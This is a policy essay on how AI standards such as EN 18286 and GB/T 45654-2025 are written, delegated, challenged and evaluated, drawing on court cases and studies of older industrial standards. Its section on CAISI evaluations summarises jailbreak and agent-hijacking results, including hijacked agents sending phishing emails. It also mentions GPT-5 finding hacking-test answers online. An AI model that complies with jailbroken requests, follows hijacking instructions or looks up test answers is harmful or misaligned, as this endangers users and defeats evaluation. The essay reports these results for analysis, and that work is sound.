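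However, none of these organisations can vote. National committees can, but ANEC's position paper on the CEN-CENELEC website says that consumer representation "remains limited in many national committees". The organisations also have little money. The EU gives ANEC, ETUC, Small Business Standards and the environmental coalition ECOS a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind. Efforts to speed up the work may reduce participation further. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed small drafting groups to finish delayed AI standards.

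The enquiry draft of EN 18286 suggests how much participation influenced the standard. It has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which is unusual for a quality management standard. But CEN-CENELEC marked the annex "informative", so it gives guidance and imposes no requirements. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists such consultation among the subjects of the published edition.

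The Chinese process gives outsiders a much smaller role. Drafts go out for public comment, but no civil society group appears among the 41 drafters. China's rules for technical committees limit any one category of members, such as producers, to half the seats. They also allow government departments and research institutes to represent the public interest, so a committee can formally comply without including a consumer organisation.

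The objection therefore has limited force against EN 18286 and considerable force against numerical thresholds such as the one in GB/T 45654-2025. It will be strongest where a European standard has to set limits on bias or remaining risk.

### What the EU's Meroni doctrine allows

European and American courts both limit how far a government can hand its powers to private bodies. The European rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steelmaker objected to payments it owed under a scheme to subsidise scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two private-law bodies to run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, if it supervised their use, but not a wide discretion that involved making policy.

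The Court has since been more flexible about public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets authority to restrict short selling, because the law closely limited that power and courts could review its use.

No EU court appears to have struck down a harmonised standard under *Meroni*. The usual defence is that the Commission has delegated no power, because companies may ignore a standard and the standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. In *James Elliott*, the case about the cracked floors in Dublin, the Court described a harmonised standard as an implementing measure that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors.

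This defence is weaker when a standard is binding in practice or when the European Commission exercises little control over it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could not interfere in the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements. If "technical content" includes how much risk is acceptable, a private committee has the kind of discretion that worried the Court in 1958.

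### Private delegation in the United States

*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a federal law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

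The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need. Challengers argued that the non-profit was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the non-profit only advised and the FCC made the decision. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, wrote separately that she doubted whether the ban on private delegation was an independent constitutional doctrine.

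Incorporation by reference fits this pattern fairly well. The reference is to a dated edition, so an agency has to approve each new edition a private committee writes before that edition becomes law. A rule that automatically adopted every quarterly edition of AIUC-1 would look much more like *Carter Coal*.

The same reasoning helps EN 18286, because the Commission's citation also covers only one edition. But official approval protects the public only if officials read the text and are willing to reject it. Courts mostly ask whether an official has the power to reject a standard, which is easier to establish than whether the official ever uses that power.

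### How officials check a standard

The Commission seems to examine the AI standards closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission uses its own staff to review these standards, instead of the outside consultants it has employed for others. One of those consultancies, EY, also had people in JTC 21.

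Officials had to judge EN 18286, the first AI standard, partly by criteria written for a different kind of document. The checklist for the final review covers requirements on the design and properties of products rather than on the company that makes them, while a quality management standard is largely about the company. Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, so the mismatch is no reason to refuse citation.

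Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the process was neither open nor balanced. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a fair reason to let providers take part, but it does not explain why the public cannot know whom each expert works for.

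The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the standards receive "meaningful substantive review" (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. EUbusiness reports that the regulation the Commission proposed in October would strengthen these bodies' duties to include civil society, academia and public authorities, and would add transparency and accountability requirements.

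In the United States, an agency normally has to respond to significant public comments before it incorporates a standard into a regulation, which puts its reasons on the record. NIST held a similar-looking consultation on the AI RMF, but did so voluntarily.

In China, the government controls standard-setting through the Standardization Administration, which sets up the technical committees and approves both their projects and the finished standards. Officials can therefore correct a text that favours industry too much, but nobody outside the government has comparable power when a text favours the government.

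### Who can challenge a bad standard?

| Text | Who can challenge it | Before whom |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the EU | Member states and the European Parliament, by formal objection | The Commission |
| The EU decision to cite it | Member states, EU institutions and people it directly concerns | The EU's courts |
| Standard incorporated in a US federal rule | People the rule harms | Federal courts |
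| NIST AI RMF | Anyone, but only by comment | NIST |
| Chinese GB or GB/T standard | Anyone, by sending feedback | The standardisation authorities |

A formal objection to a standard in the EU can fail even when a large member state makes it. Germany objected to harmonised standards for wood flooring and indoor sports floors because it thought they did not deal adequately with dangerous substances. The Commission refused to withdraw or restrict its citations of the standards, and the EU's courts rejected Germany's challenges, the last of them in 2020.

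A direct court challenge to the citation of EN 18286 has to start by early January 2027, because EU law allows only about two months plus short extensions. A rejected job applicant would struggle to show that the citation directly affected their legal position. They would have a better chance suing the employer or the software's maker in a national court. If the citation's validity mattered to the outcome, that court could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

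In the United States, a company or an injured user can ask a federal court to set aside a rule that incorporates a standard, if the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored important evidence. They can also petition the agency to change the rule. A similar lawsuit against the AI RMF itself is unlikely to succeed, because it imposes no legal duties.

American antitrust law also applies to the people who write private standards. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this campaign from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted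 the code. An AI company that packed a standards meeting to shut out a competitor would risk antitrust liability too. Antitrust law is less useful to the public if all the companies at the meeting agree on a weak standard that harms none of them.

Courts occasionally hold a standards body liable for its advice. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held the association liable to a man who caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had declined to recommend a screening test, and blood banks relied on its guidance. Other American courts have been reluctant to impose such liability, partly because volunteers might stop writing safety standards if they could be sued.

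Chinese law does not allow anyone to challenge a national standard directly in court. The authorities must collect feedback on each standard and normally review it at least every five years. If the CAC refused a chatbot developer's filing, the developer could in principle sue over the refusal and ask the court to examine any official document that the refusal relied on, provided the document ranks below a formal regulation. It is doubtful whether a recommended standard counts as such a document. Even if it did, the court could only decline to apply the standard and suggest that the issuing body change it. A developer that needs the CAC's approval for its next model also has a strong reason not to sue.

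## Does following a referenced standard make AI systems safer?

Few people can challenge a weak standard, so it matters whether the standard works. Following one makes an AI system safer only if companies do what it requires, doing so changes how the system behaves, and the standard covers the dangers that matter. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Some US defence contractors reported cybersecurity scores far above their real ones. A company can carry out every procedure in a management standard and then release the same model it would have released anyway. And a chatbot can reach the 90 percent pass mark in GB/T 45654-2025 without an assessor asking it about biological weapons.

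AI standards are too new for long-term studies of their effects, but researchers have studied similar standards in older industries for more than 25 years.

### The chemical industry's code

Public trust in chemical companies fell sharply after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

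*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. It used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file, covering 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. It then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

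The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their sectors, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Someone looking only at the members would therefore have seen a large improvement and might have credited the code.

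The study's models explain little of the variation between companies, and members may have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study measured pollution but not accidents or worker safety, which the code also covered.

Like the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, Responsible Care told companies what to organise but let them set their own targets. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that adopting such a framework alone makes an AI company's products safer. It is weaker evidence about standards that a law refers to, because no regulator backed Responsible Care. The industry seems to have decided that the original design was too weak. By 2002 it had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

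### Results from standards with outside audits

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, also sets no limit on pollution. A company has to adopt a policy, plan how to carry it out, audit itself and correct problems, much as under ISO/IEC 42001. If it wants a certificate, it also needs an outside auditor.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 3,709 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. It estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent violating air pollution rules by about 25 days a year. Because facilities choose whether to certify, the estimate adjusts for their earlier violations, inspections, size and other differences.

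Much of the estimated gain depends on that adjustment. Potoski and Prakash also report that certified facilities were in breach of the law about 11.4 percent of the time and other facilities about 12.5 percent, a gap of only four days a year. They measured compliance with the law rather than emissions, and do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law were weaker.

There is better evidence that a management standard can reduce physical harm. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard that requires only processes and procedures. The study combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from US workplaces, and compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones before and after certification. Safer workplaces were more likely to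 certify, but even after allowing for that, certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20 percent.

An outside audit does not guarantee such gains. In *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, Blackman (2011) studied more than 80,000 Mexican plants. Recently fined plants were more likely to obtain ISO 14001 certification, but regulators later fined certified plants just as often as similar uncertified ones. Blackman also reviews mixed results from richer countries. In one US study, adopting an environmental management system reduced toxic emissions, but certifying the system brought no further reduction.

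*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, another study of ISO 14001, found that adoption improved environmental performance at US factories. The study contrasts this with earlier programmes that had no independent verification, and suggests that verification may be necessary. The Mexican result suggests that it is not sufficient. A plausible explanation is that audits work better when a company also expects a visit from a capable regulator, although none of these studies tests that directly.

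The injury results may also be hard to repeat for AI. When a worker loses a finger, the employer knows and can trace the cause. A company that sells hiring software may never learn that the software rejected a good applicant, so its managers could hold every review the standard requires without seeing the harm.

The same gap makes ISO/IEC 42001 difficult to evaluate. The standard dates from 2023, so nobody can yet have followed certified companies for close to the 22 years that the injury study covered. Researchers would also need to count harms the same way at certified and uncertified companies. US factories must report their toxic releases every year, but AI companies generally publish nothing comparable for each product.

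### The breast implants behind an approved quality system

The EU's AI Act takes its use of outside assessors, called notified bodies, from older EU product laws. One of the worst failures under those laws involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP used a silicone gel different from the one in its approved file. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by then.

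PIP had time to prepare for its auditors. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, told the courts that TÜV Rheinland visited only eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that PIP hid its home-made gel during the annual audits.

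The purchasing records could have exposed the fraud. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. The auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department, but they apparently never compared its purchases with the factory's output.

It was unclear whether the law required them to. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal courts then reached very different decisions about the certifier, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out. The court in Aix-en-Provence found it liable. In 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned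 part of the judgment but agreed that the mismatch in the records was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. In 2024 it again held that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

EN 18286 also concerns a provider's quality system. An auditor could find that a company has good procedures for testing its models without discovering that users are getting a different model from the one the company tested. This substitution would be easier to hide than PIP's, because replacing a model doesn't require a delivery of materials. To detect it, an auditor could compare the version named in the test report with the live service's logs, and test the service without notice.

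The PIP case shows that an audit of procedures can miss a dangerous product for more than seven years when the company wants to deceive the auditor. It is weaker evidence about honest companies, because French courts convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud. A single scandal also cannot show how often audits fail. Most providers of high-risk AI under Annex III of the AI Act will not need an outside auditor.

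### Safety tests of Chinese models

China is a good place to look for effects on AI itself, because its filing system pressures developers to meet a standard with specific tests. The companies' assessment reports are not public, but some Chinese developers release their models' weights (the files that contain a trained model), which outsiders can test. DeepSeek and Z.ai both release weights, and both offer chatbots to the public in China, so the filing system covers them.

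In September 2025 NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published results comparing three DeepSeek models with US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The US models responded to 8 percent. AI agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents based on US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

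A newer Chinese model had more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used a public jailbreak. However, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones.

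These tests did not cover the services that the companies file with the Chinese authorities. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers, and warned that results from Z.ai's own service could differ, especially on safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the DeepSeek tests also used locally run weights. A company's own service may have filters that block harmful questions or answers. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI left such filters on for the US models but added none to the Chinese ones. The comparison is fair for someone who plans to run the downloaded model, but less fair for someone using the company's chatbot.

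The results are still relevant to GB/T 45654-2025, because that standard also tests a model's output before any filtering. They mainly show what the standard leaves out, since a model could pass and still give the answers that worried CAISI.

The Chinese and American tests conflict on politics. NIST faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The Chinese standard treats harm to the country's image as a risk. A developer that trained its model to pass the Chinese test might therefore get a worse result from NIST.

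The two evaluations also cannot show whether the standard made models safer over time. GLM-5.2 was released after GB/T 45654-2025 took effect and the tested DeepSeek models were released before, but the models come from different companies and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek was also already subject to the filing system, which used the 2024 technical document as its guide. CAISI has an interest in the comparison, since its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI and the Commerce Secretary presented the 2025 results as proof that American AI "dominates". Tests by a body in a third country would therefore be useful, though CAISI's interest is no reason to dismiss its measurements.

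### Why committees write about process

A standards committee could fill gaps like these by adding tests for cyberattacks or hijacking. It would first have to agree on tests that different laboratories could run with similar results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why this is difficult under the AI Act:

- The same model can give different answers to the same question. Engineers can remove much of this variation in a laboratory, but then the test may no longer resemble real use.
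- Many benchmarks reward a model for recognising familiar patterns, and its score can fall sharply when the data change slightly.
- Bias and manipulation depend on the setting, so a single score says little about them.
- Companies update their models often, which can make a test result out of date.

When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, a short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer changed the scores by 5 to 10 percent. If a standard had a pass mark in that range, the choice of instruction could decide whether the model passed. In tests of hacking skills, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three problems by finding the answers online.

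Even a reliable test needs a threshold. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set one that suits every use, because a rate of missed cases tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Such a standard can still require a company to analyse risks, test, keep records and monitor its system, which is partly why so much of the European programme concerns process.

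Bisconti and Galisai propose two ways forward. The first is to require that the measured properties stay stable when conditions vary, instead of expecting identical outputs. Laboratories would report how much their results differed between runs. This is sensible, but the committee has to pick the right property. Suppose hiring software screens the same 1,000 applicants twice and rejects 600 each time. The rejection rate is stable, but 50 people might be rejected only the first time and another 50 only the second, so the outcome for 100 applicants would depend on chance.

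They also propose keeping the test methods in general standards and putting the thresholds in separate documents for each sector. A document for clinical software, for example, could set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage tool must identify. Doctors and health regulators are better placed to choose that number than a general AI committee. But someone has to write a document for every important sector, and the EU has not yet finished the general standards. Until the sector documents exist, a company could follow a general standard fully without meeting any agreed level of performance.

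Process requirements can be useful in the meantime. The workplace safety standard reduced injuries without setting a limit on them. But employers already knew how to count injuries, whereas an AI company that follows a good testing procedure with a poor test may only become more confident in a dangerous system.

### Can standards keep up?

Even the four-year average that the European Commission hopes to reach for developing a standard, down from six, is slow compared with AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. If that pace held, the length after m months would grow by a factor of

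2^(m / 3.6)

| Interval | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Revision of AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents | 1.8 times |
| 11.5 months | EN 18286, from public enquiry to citation | 9 times |
| 4 years | The Commission's target for developing a standard | 10,000 times |
| 5 years | Expected revision of ISO/IEC 42001 | 100,000 times |
| 6 years | Current average for developing a standard | 1 million times |

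The last three rows assume that the trend continues, and nobody knows whether it will last that long. But even the ninefold growth during the last stages of EN 18286 could take models from completing one-hour tasks to completing a full day's work. A committee that started writing a standard with chatbots in mind might finish it when companies were already using agents.

A duty to keep logs, report incidents or name a responsible manager can remain useful through many generations of models, but tests go out of date much faster. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, so the model would have had a perfect score under a standard that listed only those attacks. But when CAISI used software to search for new attacks, hijacking GLM-5.2 took fewer attempts than hijacking the closed US models.

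An undated reference is the quickest legal way to keep requirements up to date. If a committee adds a test for a newly discovered attack, companies have to run it as soon as the new edition takes effect. But the committee can weaken a test just as quickly, without a public authority's approval. The EU's dated citations prevent this but delay the legal benefit of a better edition.

The Commission's proposal would allow interim documents, which would probably be most valuable to small companies that cannot design their own tests. But a company might have to pay for a second round of testing if the final version differs, and regulators would be accepting evidence based on a document that had not completed the usual review.

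Frequent revision keeps the tests current and still lets the law refer to a specific edition, but everyone has to keep up with the changes. If a full round of testing took six weeks and every quarterly edition required a new round, a company would spend 24 weeks of the year on testing. Large developers could assign a permanent team to this, while a start-up might have to delay its product. Consumer groups and trade unions, which already struggle to pay for committee work, would find it harder to comment on four editions a year. Customers would also have trouble comparing a certificate from March with one from October.

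It seems better to revise some parts more often than others. A law could refer to a dated standard for record-keeping, incident reports and the general method of testing, and that standard could require companies to use a separate collection of tests that changes more often. Bisconti and Galisai similarly recommend regular updates to collections of simulated threats. GB/T 45654-2025 already separates the tests from the standard by calling for providers to update their question banks every month, but it lets them write the questions themselves.

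An independent public body could maintain the collection instead. It would hold much of the power that an undated reference gives to a committee, so companies and the public would need to know how it chose the tests and when it planned to change them. But it could not publish every question in advance, because developers could train their models to pass them.
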